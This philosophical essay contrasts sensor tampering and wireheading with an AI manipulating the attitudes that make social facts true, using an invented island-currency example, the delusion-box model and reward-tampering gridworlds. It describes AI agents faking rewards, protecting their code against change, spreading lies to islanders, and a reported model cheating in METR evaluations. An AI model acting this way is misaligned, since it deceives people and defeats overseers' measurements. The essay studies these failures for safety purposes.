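# Manipulating the attitudes that make a social fact true: how it differs from sensor tampering and wireheading

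## Goals, signals and facts that depend on acceptance

Sensor tampering and wireheading are failures in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces the evidence of success at a task without succeeding. A system that tampers with a sensor changes how a signal depends on the fact it reports, so that the signal looks good whatever the fact is. Researchers call this measurement tampering when the signal is a set of measurements. A system that wireheads takes control of its own reward, so that the reward no longer depends on the task. Both descriptions depend on the fact staying the same while the system interferes with the evidence about it. But a system can change some social facts by manipulating people. Whether a slip of paper is money, for example, depends partly on whether people treat it as money, so the system can turn the paper into money and leave every signal accurate.

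AI safety researchers study corrupted signals. Facts like the one about the slip of paper belong to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of the social world. No single work seems to explain how the two subjects fit together, and the philosophers of money did not have AI systems in mind, so applying their ideas to such systems is an inference.

### What a system is for, and what it learns from

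People build an AI system to bring about some state of the world, but they train and check it through signals. A signal is anything the system or its overseers treat as evidence of success, such as a camera image, a survey result or a reward number. Suppose a town wants clean water and puts an AI system in charge of its treatment plant. The engineers can't feed the cleanness of the water directly into a training program, so they put a probe in the outflow pipe and write a program that records a reward of 1 when the probe's reading is under the legal limit and 0 when it is over. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training such systems, the training program adjusts the system so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The town's overseers also rely on signals. They read the probe's log, perhaps send a water sample to a laboratory, and judge the plant by the results.

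The reward therefore depends on two links: the water affects the probe, and the probe produces the number used as the reward. As long as both links hold, a system that earns more reward also delivers cleaner water. If either breaks, training will favour a fouled probe just as readily as clean water, because it uses only the number.

Changing only the signal about the water, or people's beliefs about it, does not change how clean the water is. A rag over the probe alters the reading but doesn't remove any bacteria. A publicity campaign might convince every resident that the water is safe, but the bacteria would still be there.

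### Brute facts and institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, asks how a world of physical particles comes to contain money, government, property and marriage. His work on the question begins by distinguishing brute facts, which can hold independently of human beings and their institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), an exchange between Searle and his critic Barry Smith, gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

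A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but nothing about the paper and ink of a twenty-euro note explains why it can be used to buy lunch. On Searle's account, it can be used this way only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. He calls this kind of function a status function and expresses the general pattern as "X counts as Y in context C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) applies this formula to the dollar, where a piece of paper from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

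The formula can be applied repeatedly, so that one status becomes the basis for another. In Searle's illustration, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as entering a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Each status also brings deontic powers, Searle's term for rights, duties, permissions and obligations. A person who holds money can discharge a debt, and the creditor has a reason to treat the debt as settled whether or not he wants to.

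An institutional fact holds only because a community treats something as having a status. Collective acceptance is the shared attitude of treating the thing as having that status and expecting others to do the same. People can accept an arrangement without liking it. Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, quotes Searle's remark that people often go along with institutions they disagree with and "may even wish to destroy". Acceptance also has to last. Searle holds that people keep status functions in existence by continuing to represent them as existing, which is why revolutionaries try to change vocabulary. In Russia they wanted everyone to say "comrade" and drop the old forms of address, because those forms helped maintain the old statuses.

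Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, explains that Searle separates two senses of "subjective". Money is subjective in its mode of existence, since it would not exist without the minds that sustain it, but claims about it can still be objectively true or false. A tourist who thinks the euro is play money is wrong, and a survey of what people accept in payment can be accurate or inaccurate.

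Whole populations can get a particular object wrong, too. In Smith and Searle, Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills. Albanians count the bills as dollars, but they are not dollars, and an American bank could soon establish this. Searle replies that calling the bills fake already appeals to "preferred criteria" by which people count some pieces of paper as dollars, and the forger's paper fails them. He adds that he meant the formula as a mnemonic, not a definition. The reply is fair, but it makes the bill's status depend on acceptance of the criteria rather than acceptance of the individual bill. Philosophers dispute how many social facts attitudes settle even in this indirect way.

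### Causing a fact and being part of it

A mint causes coins to exist, whereas people's acceptance of the coins is part of what it is for them to be money. Similarly, the Battle of the Somme, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is part of the First World War rather than a cause of it, while the formation of the Triple Alliance, more than thirty years before the war, is a cause.

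The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) defines two kinds of social construction, causal and constitutive. X causally constructs Y if X causes Y to exist or persist, or controls the properties typical of its kind. X constitutively constructs Y if X's conceptual or social activity regarding a thing is metaphysically necessary for that thing to be a Y, meaning that the thing could not possibly be a Y without that activity. The entry illustrates the difference with a watch. In practice, no watch comes about unless somebody has the concept of one, but it is possible, though extremely unlikely, that an object with all the inner workings of a watch has always lain on a heath. A cocktail party could not exist independently of people's concepts in this way, because on Searle's view a gathering is a cocktail party only if the people at it recognise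 it as one.

Some facts about a coin depend on acceptance and others don't. Metal discs exactly like coins could in principle form without a mint, but on Searle's account they could not be money unless people accepted either the discs themselves or some rule that covers them.

Ordinary verbs blur the difference between what causes a fact and what the fact is based on. People "make" coins and also "make" something money, and older philosophers used verbs in the same two ways. In *Social Ontology*, Epstein discusses Samuel von Pufendorf, who argued in 1672 that property "proceeds from" tacit agreement. Epstein reads this as a claim about the basis of property, although it sounds like one about its history.

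It is therefore easy to confuse the causes of an institutional fact, the evidence for it, and the attitudes that partly constitute it. An advertisement urging people to take a new coin may be a cause of the coin's becoming money. A poll that finds most people taking it is evidence that it has become money. The attitudes of the people who take it are constitutive attitudes, meaning that people's holding them is part of what makes the fact true. In the clean-water case, what residents think about their water may be evidence of its condition, or may cause somebody to repair the plant, but it is not part of what makes the water clean.

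According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that the institutional facts at a given moment depend on the community's attitudes at that moment, together with any traces past events have left in the present. Other philosophers think these facts also depend on history itself. That seems right for some offices, since nobody is President of the United States unless an election has taken place. But if Searle is right about money, how people came to accept a coin does not affect whether it is money now.

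### The island and the five plans

An invented example shows how these relations differ. An island has 100 inhabitants and a stock of wooden tokens. The tokens are money if and only if at least 80 islanders accept them as payment. Only 60 currently do, so the tokens are not money. Someone instructs an AI system to turn the tokens into money.

The 80 per cent threshold is a stipulation, and no real economy has such a line. Larue complains that Searle is obscure about how, in practice, people collectively recognise something as an institution. Using a sharp number does not harm the argument and lets us check each case. Larue also notes that recognition is not enough, because a thing must function as money to be money. So accepting a token on the island means being ready to hand over fish, rope or a day's work for it, expecting that others will take it in turn.

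Two signals track progress. A survey counts the islanders who accept the tokens. A reward register, the computer memory that stores the system's reward, holds 1 if the survey result is 80 or more and 0 otherwise. The register cannot hold a value above 1.

The system could manipulate the signals. Under the false-survey plan, which is sensor tampering, it falsifies the survey result as 85, which makes the register show 1. Under the register plan, which is wireheading, it leaves the survey alone and writes the 1 directly into the register. In both cases, sixty islanders accept the tokens, as before.

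The system could manipulate the islanders' attitudes. Under the false-story plan, it spreads the lie that a storehouse on the far shore will exchange tokens for silver. Of the forty people who had refused tokens, 25 now accept them, partly for the silver and partly because they expect their neighbours to accept them for the same reason. This brings the number who accept tokens to 85. Under the no-lie plan, the system says nothing false but controls what each islander sees. It repeatedly shows them a fisherman who has just bought a net with tokens and a popular neighbour who accepts them, but never the shopkeeper who refused them. Eventually, 85 people accept tokens.

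The system could instead make the false story true by setting up a storehouse with real silver in it and telling people about it. Under this real-reserve plan, 85 again come to accept.

The island's tokens are money even though people accept them because of a lie. The only condition is that 80 people accept them, and 85 do. The forger's bills in Albania were not dollars because they fell short of criteria that people already had for dollars, but the island has no criterion about silver. An institution can also exist when a belief underlying it is false. Flynn argues that many institutions rest on beliefs about a reality independent of them, beliefs that "might be often, maybe always, false". Egyptians accorded the Pharaoh his powers because they believed he was descended from the sun god, and he was Pharaoh even though that belief was false. Flynn has cosmic and political convictions in mind,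 not rumours about a storehouse, but the structure looks the same.

The silver matters less than the islanders suppose. In *Money*, Searle (2017) describes the idea that money needs backing to function as the most important deception in the institution of money. If he is right, a full storehouse helps make the tokens money only by encouraging people to accept them, and an empty one that people believe is full helps just as much for as long as they believe it. Whether the storehouse contains silver is a separate fact, like whether the water contains bacteria. That fact differs between the false-story plan and the real-reserve plan, but nobody asked the system to bring it about, and neither the survey nor the register is about it.

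| Plan | Islanders who accept | Survey result | Reward register | Are the tokens money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any plan | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |
| False-survey | 60 | 85 | 1 | No |
| Register | 60 | 60 | 1 | No |
| False-story | 85 | 85 | 1 | Yes |
| No-lie | 85 | 85 | 1 | Yes |
| Real-reserve | 85 | 85 | 1 | Yes |

An overseer could catch the false-survey plan by going round the island and counting, since a count of 60 would not match the survey's 85. Comparing the register with the survey would expose the register plan. The rows for the false-story, no-lie and real-reserve plans are identical. Under all three, a recount gives 85, the survey is accurate, the register holds what it should, and the tokens are money. Yet most people would object to the false story, many would be uneasy about the no-lie plan, and few would object much to a real reserve honestly announced. What, if anything,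 has gone wrong under the false-story and no-lie plans, and can methods built to catch corrupted signals detect it?

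## Sensor tampering and wireheading: a signal that parts from a separate fact

### The delusion box

A rag over a probe spoils one reading, but an agent (a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) might in principle alter all of its observations. Ring and Orseau modelled this possibility in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device they called the delusion box.

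Their agents are idealisations. At each step, an agent computes which action has the highest expected value across every possible future. No computer could do this calculation in full, but the idealisation shows what a perfect planner would do with a given objective. If a perfect planner feeds itself false observations, the reason can't be a lack of intelligence.

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and the box, which stands between that world and the agent. Each step then runs as follows:

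1. The agent chooses an action with two components: a move in the inner environment and a program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the move and produces its true output.
3. The box runs the agent's program on the true output and passes the result to the agent.

The agent's observation is d(action, true output), where d is the function the box computes. At first, d leaves the true output unchanged. Nobody tells the agent that the box exists, but by assumption the agent has explored enough to assign as high a probability as necessary to its existence.

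If such an agent ran the town's water plant, its move might be to open a valve, and its program for the box might turn every bacteria count into zero. Opening the valve affects the water, but the program affects only what the agent receives and can't make the water cleaner or dirtier, because Ring and Orseau stipulate that the inner environment has no access to the program. They do so for simplicity, and to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

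### What four agents do with the box

The paper compares four agents that plan in the same way and differ in what they maximise.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, a number between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1 at every step. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still receives accurate information about the world, but the world no longer affects its reward.

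The goal-seeking agent scores only once, when its observations fit a pattern that indicates it has reached the goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. It programs the box to produce the shortest pattern that fits. Suppose the real work would take ten steps and the shortest pattern takes three. If the box exists, faking the pattern is worth 2⁷, or 128, times as much as doing the work. The agent will use the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/128.

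The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so it causes errors, but a box that repeats a simple sequence causes none. Once the agent considers the box probable enough, it sets up such a sequence. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, both this agent and the goal-seeking agent have to overwrite the true observations to get their scores, so they blind themselves.

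Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gains value from observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment, and the box can't supply many of those because it runs a program the agent wrote. While the box is replacing the true output, the agent learns nothing more about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems.

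They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would be little help to the town, because it has no particular reason to clean the water and might learn more from watching an outbreak. It avoids the box because it seeks information, which the box can't fake. People who want clean water, or money on an island, want a state of the world other than knowledge, and they have to find a signal for it.

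### When faking the reward pays

The reinforcement-learning agent's decision depends on a short calculation. Let P(box) be the probability the agent assigns to a box existing, and let r be the reward it expects per step if a box exists and the agent does not use it.

If the agent programs the box to output 1, it expects at least P(box) × 1, since a box that exists delivers the full reward. If it does not use the box, it expects r in the case where a box exists. In the case where there is none, it can't earn more than 1. Its expected reward without the box is therefore at most

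P(box) × r + (1 − P(box)) × 1.

The agent is certain to use the box once the least it can expect from using it exceeds the most it can expect otherwise:

P(box) > P(box) × r + 1 − P(box).

Moving the P(box) terms to the left gives P(box) × (2 − r) > 1, and so

P(box) > 1/(2 − r).

This condition is sufficient, but the agent may switch before it holds, so Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" when the condition holds. The calculation favours honest work because it assumes the agent gets a perfect reward in every world without a box. If the agent instead expects a reward of r from honest work whether or not a box exists, it will use the box by the time P(box) exceeds r.

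| Expected reward without the box, r | Ring and Orseau's bound, 1/(2 − r) | Bound if honest work earns r in every world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On either assumption, an agent that gets little reward from its task needs less evidence that faking the reward is possible before it will do so. Hard tasks are therefore more dangerous. An agent that already gets nearly the maximum has little to gain from faking, since the reward can't exceed 1.

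An agent in this condition may still do harm to protect its code, even if it needs nothing else from the world. Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that nothing can happen to the agent, and let the environment read and rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a simpleton program that sets the reward to 0. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only objective is to keep its code intact. Its reward stays at 1 as long as its program survives, so it has reason to remove threats to the program.

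### Tampering with the reward function and with its input

The delusion box combines two parts that engineers build separately in a real system: the program that calculates the reward and the equipment that gathers the program's information. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) treat interference with each part as a separate problem. They also distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage it to complete the task its designers had in mind.

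Designers install a program as the reward function and hope it will match the one they intend, perhaps after some corrections, provided certain conditions hold. Typical conditions are that the agent does not alter the program's source code or interfere with the feedback people use to train the program. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

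A reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, since a robot's camera shows different things when the robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input, the information the reward function receives, if it "changes the relationship beyond its intended range of variation". In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

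Everitt and colleagues illustrate both problems in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its task is to bring only diamonds to a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks.

In the version with a vulnerable reward function, two parameters set the reward for each rock and each diamond to either +1 or −1. They start out the wrong way round, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. The agent corrects them by visiting a tile that represents the user. But it can also avoid that tile, and it can flip a parameter by standing on the parameter's tile. For a grid with one diamond and two rocks, the rewards are as follows.

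| What the agent does | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and brings the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings the rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and brings everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and bring everything. Visiting the user also changes the reward function, but does not count as tampering, because the designers meant the agent to do it. So the definition depends partly on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from a description of states and actions alone. Someone also has to specify which tiles make up the reward function and what the agent should leave alone.

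In the version with a vulnerable input, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible when the agent looks at the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The reward function works correctly throughout, but the real diamond hasn't moved, so the intended reward stays at zero.

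An agent can get unearned reward without tampering. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. Its sensors are accurate and its reward function computes what the designers wrote, but they wrote the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues exclude most such cases, often called reward gaming, from their definitions.

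### Wires in the head

The image behind the word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. According to Everitt and colleagues, the experimenters put an electrode into the pleasure centre of the rat's brain, so that pressing a button increased the animal's "reward" directly. The rats quickly became addicted to the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. A rat's pleasure in food normally goes with being fed, but the electrode provided pleasure while the rat's body still needed food.

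Some writers on AI apply "wireheading" to nearly every kind of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention a narrower use, in which an agent tampers with the source code of its reward function or with the function's output. They treat interference with human feedback as another way of tampering with the function. The narrower use fits the rats well, because the current bypassed whatever in the brain normally connects pleasure to food.

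The delusion box is harder to classify because the label depends on where one places the reward function. Everitt and colleagues call it input tampering, since they picture a box that encloses both the agent and its reward function and feeds the function false information. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward arrives as part of the observation and the box overwrites it, which looks more like wireheading. Either way, the box doesn't change the true output of the inner environment.

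### The fact that stays where it is

All these accounts describe the state of the world separately from how the signal depends on it, so the agent can change that dependence without changing the state. In the gridworld, standing on a parameter tile changes how much reward the agent gets for a diamond but does not move any diamonds, and a picture on the lens changes what the camera shows but does not create any diamonds. The observed and intended rewards are functions of the same world, and tampering makes them differ.

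These accounts require only that changing the signal doesn't by itself change the fact. The fact can still change in other ways, as when an agent pushes a diamond into the goal area or an engineer disinfects a reservoir.

Everitt and colleagues suggest in a footnote that we can identify the relationship between a signal and its fact by considering what would happen to the signal if someone intervened on the fact. Suppose someone removes a real diamond from the goal area while the agent is looking at it. If the lens is clean, the reward function's count falls by one, but if fake diamonds cover the whole view, the count stays the same. In the second case, the signal can no longer respond to the fact, even when the count happens to be right.

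The separation between signal and fact is an assumption that can fail. Everitt and colleagues discuss one remedy for tampering, which is to have an agent judge its plans by its current reward function, not one it might have later. Their argument for it assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In their example of a reward function that isn't private, other people can inspect it, so the agent may change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. The change then affects the world through those people's behaviour.

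A case can involve manipulating people and still fit these definitions. Everitt and colleagues cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". They count this as reward tampering by systems already in use, if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to show people useful content. The users serve as the sensor here. Their likes are evidence that an article is useful, and an algorithm that makes people more excitable gets more likes from the same article. A false article about tides remains unreliable however many people like it. The definitions apply because the fact the signal is about stays the same even though people's feelings have changed.

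### One model, three measurements

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues judged that existing reinforcement-learning agents were mostly not capable of serious tampering. By 2026, exploits had become common enough to disrupt the measurement of AI systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. Evaluators estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They fit a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though it may finish much faster.

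Sol cheated in some of its runs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR normally counts these runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

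METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but these do not settle how to score a run that cheats.

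The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, though all three describe the same model on the same tasks. Changing the scoring rule changed the estimate, but not Sol's ability. Each run either solved its task within the rules or didn't. METR has human reviewers examine the runs that its checks flag, and they can compare the score with what happened in the run.

METR's "cheating" is a wider category than tampering, since a model can use a forbidden strategy while the scoring works as its designers intended. Rates of reward hacking, in which a model optimises its score instead of pursuing the task's actual goal, vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

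### The false survey and the register

On the island, the feature that matters to the task is the number of people who accept the tokens. The intended reward is 1 if that number is at least 80 and 0 otherwise. The observed reward is whatever the register holds.

Under the false-survey plan, the system changes how the survey result depends on the islanders, so that it would still be 85 if thirty more people refused tokens tomorrow. An honest survey might be off by two or three because somebody was away fishing. Its designer would allow for that, but could not have intended an error of any size. The program that turns the result into a reward still works correctly, since it received 85 and recorded 1. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with the input.

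Under the register plan, the system overwrites the 0 that the reward function should return, which is tampering with the function's output, or wireheading in the narrower sense. The survey would still detect it if the islanders changed their minds, but the reward would stay the same. In both plans the observed reward is 1, while the intended reward is 0 because only 60 people accept the tokens. That number stays at 60 only if the islanders don't see the false result. If the system published it, some of them might start accepting tokens because they thought their neighbours did.

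The system can carry out either plan without misinforming itself. It can keep an accurate count for its own use and falsify only the count that determines its reward. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent lets true observations through and replaces the reward. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has more reason to tamper when the reward function's observations are separate from its own, because it can then corrupt them without losing any information.

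The delusion-box calculation also helps show when a reward-maximising system would choose either plan. Let P(box) now stand for the probability the system assigns to successfully falsifying the survey or the register, and let r be the reward it expects if it leaves both alone. r takes into account anything the system might do among the islanders, including lying to them. Ring and Orseau did not discuss such a case, but their arithmetic covers it. If the system can only argue honestly, and has one chance in ten of persuading enough people, then r is 0.1 and it will tamper if P(box) is at least 0.53. If it has a false story about silver that is almost certain to win over 25 more islanders, r is close to 1 even with the survey and the register working as they should. Tampering can add at most 1 − r, so the system has almost no reason to touch either of them.

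## Which social facts attitudes make, and how far

The lie about silver works because the islanders' acceptance makes the tokens money, whereas a lie about the town's water would not remove any bacteria. Many social facts are harder to classify than these examples, and philosophers disagree about how much depends on people's attitudes. The correct answer determines what a system could make true by manipulating people and what it could only make them believe.

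### Kinds and instances

People can make every bill of a certain type count as money without thinking about each one. *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) takes up Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. The bill is still money, even though nobody ever has a belief about it.

By contrast, a perfect counterfeit dollar, like the forged dollars in Albania, is not money even if everyone who handles it believes it is, because it did not come from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing.

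Searle can explain both cases because he separates the type from the individual bill. Ten-dollar bills in general are money only if people regard them as money. Whether a particular piece of paper is one of those bills depends on where it came from, and beliefs can't change that.

### What a community can't get wrong

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, turns this idea into a definition. Let K be an institutional kind, such as money, and let C be a set of conditions, such as being a bill of a certain pattern from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. An object x is K if and only if, for some C:

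1. the community collectively accepts that anything that meets C is K, and
2. x meets C.

The bill under the floorboards is money because it meets the accepted conditions, and the counterfeit isn't, no matter how many people believe it meets them.

The definition implies that a community can't be wrong about a condition it accepts as sufficient for being money. If the community accepts that anything that meets C is money, then any object that meets C satisfies both clauses of the definition and so is money. The community lays down what counts as money by accepting this principle. By contrast, on the realist view that Thomasson uses for comparison, chemists have to find out what gold is, and everyone could turn out to be wrong about what makes something gold. A community that has money also can't be ignorant of everything that makes something money, because nothing is money until the community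 accepts some sufficient condition.

This protection covers only conditions that people accept as sufficient, so a community that also believes nothing can be money without silver backing could be wrong about that. People can also be wrong about the source of their institutions. They may think God established their king or their laws when, on Thomasson's account, their own acceptance did. The protection is also limited to the community whose acceptance creates the institution. A foreign trader could be wrong about everything that makes the island's tokens money, and he would have to investigate it as he would a fact of nature.

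Changing people's present attitudes also doesn't change past social facts. Thomasson notes that if people suddenly switch from cowry shells to gold, the shells stop being money, but it remains true that they once were, and everyone who uses money later could be wrong about that. A system that convinced all 100 islanders that their great-grandparents had used tokens as money would not change what their great-grandparents used.

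Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, argues that accounts of this form don't establish that money depends on acceptance. They state only that the two go together in every possible situation, which can be true of two things even if neither depends on the other. If numbers exist necessarily, then no marriage exists without the number two, yet marriage doesn't depend on the number two. One repair is to say that acceptance grounds the fact that something is money. Grounding is a non-causal relation in which one fact holds because of another. The island example needs this stronger claim, since the system changes people's acceptance in order to change what the tokens are.

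Mason argues that even if the repair works, it does not make money any less real. Knowing that Sacramento is the capital of California is partly grounded in believing it, and the knowledge is no less real for that. Khalidi makes a similar point about tigers, which could not exist without life but are still objective. So the money that the false-story plan produces is not pretend merely because it depends on what people think.

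### Recessions, wars and permanent residents

Khalidi asks of each social kind whether it exists only if people have attitudes towards it, and whether each instance of it exists only if people have attitudes towards that instance. He uses "attitude" to mean any state of mind that represents the thing, such as a belief, whether or not the person approves of it.

| Examples | Must people have attitudes towards the kind? | Must people have attitudes towards each instance? |
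|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

A country can be in recession even if nobody there has the concept of one, a point that Khalidi credits to Thomasson. Recessions do depend on minds, because goods would not be in demand if nobody wanted anything. But the attitudes they depend on are about buying, selling and hiring, and people don't need to have any attitudes about recessions.

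Suppose a government tells an AI system to end a recession. The system could falsify the statistics or convince every resident that the economy is growing. Neither would itself be growth, although optimistic residents might spend more and so help cause a recovery. The system could also manipulate people into buying things they have no use for. If they bought enough, the recession would really end, and honest statistics would show it, because spending is part of a recovery. So a system can sometimes make a social fact true by manipulating people, even when attitudes towards that kind of fact are not part of what makes it true.

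Khalidi thinks war requires people to have some idea of war, because armies fight wars according to rules, even if they often break those rules. But a particular war can go unrecognised. He imagines a border skirmish between Ruritania and Lusitania that drags on until it is a war, although nobody at the time considers it one. A historian could later establish that it was a war from the number of troops, the casualties and the length of the fighting.

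Searle disagrees. He imagines a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. He says it is still a party, because "part of being a war is being thought to be a war". Khalidi replies that a judge or bystander could correctly call it a brawl even if every guest denied it. Khalidi's answer seems better, because if Searle were right, a system could end a war by persuading both countries that they were at peace, even if their armies kept shelling each other.

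Attitudes can't make just anything into money. Khalidi points out that people in a hot country could not use ice as money, and nobody could use a rock the size of the moon.

Permanent residence depends much more on what people decide. Nobody is a permanent resident of a country until its officials judge that she meets the conditions. Their decision usually settles her status even if they wrongly believe she has a criminal record. The legislature can make the conditions as arbitrary as it likes. Khalidi's example is a law requiring permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. A legislature could change who qualifies for residence by changing such a law, but this would not change anyone's ability to swim.

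### Setting up a category and falling under it

In his 2025 book *Social Ontology*, Epstein treats Khalidi's two questions as special cases of a broader distinction between the facts that set up a category, which he calls its anchors, and the facts that make a particular thing meet the category's membership conditions. He also thinks Khalidi's table lacks a row for cases such as gifts. People in a gift economy may have no attitudes towards gift economies, but an object is a gift only if somebody has an attitude towards it.

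Pufendorf's theory of property illustrates the distinction. He observed that in some societies an animal captured on someone else's land belongs to the captor, and in others to the landowner. Under the first rule, capturing a deer makes it the hunter's property. In his theory, tacit agreement and God's grant of the earth to mankind together make capture the condition that determines ownership. People's reasons for agreeing are causes of the agreement. For instance, nations began to make pacts about parts of the sea when they started using warships.

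A court may have to deal with both anchors and membership conditions. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people brought a case against the state of Queensland over Mer, an island where their people had lived since before British colonisation. When the High Court of Australia decided the case in 1992, it considered the permanent structures the islanders had built along the coast, the villages they had named and their customs about who was to live where. Those facts helped show whether the islanders met the court's conditions for title to the land. Epstein also asks whether those were the right conditions, and according to whose conception of law, which is a question about what sets up ownership in the first place.

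A system tasked with making a hunter the owner of a deer could interfere at either level. It could plant evidence that he caught a deer somebody else had caught, deceiving people about whether he met the condition. Or it could persuade the society to give ownership of every deer to the first person who reports it, then have the hunter report this one.

Philosophers dispute whether anchors are also part of what it is to belong to a category. Epstein has argued that they are not, and Guala, Schaffer and Haslanger are among those who disagree. Whether acceptance is part of being money or only sets up the category, a change in what the islanders accept changes which things are money, and no further process has to carry that change to the tokens.

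### Rules in equilibrium

Anchors need not be attitudes. Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks give the main role to behaviour and to what people expect of one another. They describe institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning that people follow the rules and nobody would do better by being the only one to break them. For example, drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do.

Suppose a fisherman on the island can trade a fish worth 4 to him for a token. If the ropemaker accepts tokens, he can exchange his for rope worth 5 to him; otherwise it is worth nothing. If the probability that she accepts it is p, the token is worth 5p to him on average, so he expects to gain from the trade when 5p > 4, or p > 0.8.

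If everyone is in his position, each person gains by doing what they expect the others to do, whether that is accepting tokens or refusing them. Either pattern can sustain itself, and a shared rule that tokens are money helps people settle on accepting them. According to Mason, Guala treats the conditions that people accept as coordination devices of this sort, which make cooperation easier, but holds that the cooperative behaviour itself is necessary and sufficient for money.

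This view and Thomasson's differ in some cases. Suppose all the islanders sign a charter that declares the tokens money and then go on bartering. The tokens are money on a literal reading of Thomasson's definition, but not on Guala's view, since nobody uses them. Now suppose the islanders buy and sell with tokens every day but have no concept of money. Guala's view seems to make the tokens money, whereas Khalidi thinks money requires attitudes that involve the category. Thomasson is closer to Guala here than her definition suggests, because she allows that a practice of accepting some things and rejecting others can take the place of explicit principles.

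The island example does not decide between them, because accepting a token there includes being ready to hand over goods for it. But the choice between them can determine whether the system has changed the fact or only a signal of it. Suppose the system gets 25 refusers to say sincerely that tokens are money, although they would still turn tokens away at their stalls. If their declared attitude is enough, the system has made the tokens money. If behaviour decides it, still only 60 people take tokens, and a survey of what people say has become unreliable.

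### Forging a token and changing the rule

Suppose 85 of the 100 islanders now accept tokens from the official stock, so those tokens are money. Someone then tells the system to turn a piece of driftwood into money. It could carve the wood into a perfect copy of a token and circulate it. All 100 islanders might accept the copy without question, but it is not money because it did not come from the stock. The system would have deceived them about a separate fact, the origin of the wood, much as taping a picture to a camera's lens produces a false image of the scene.

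It could instead persuade the islanders to accept any token of the right shape, wherever it came from. The copy would then meet the accepted conditions and become money without anyone altering it.

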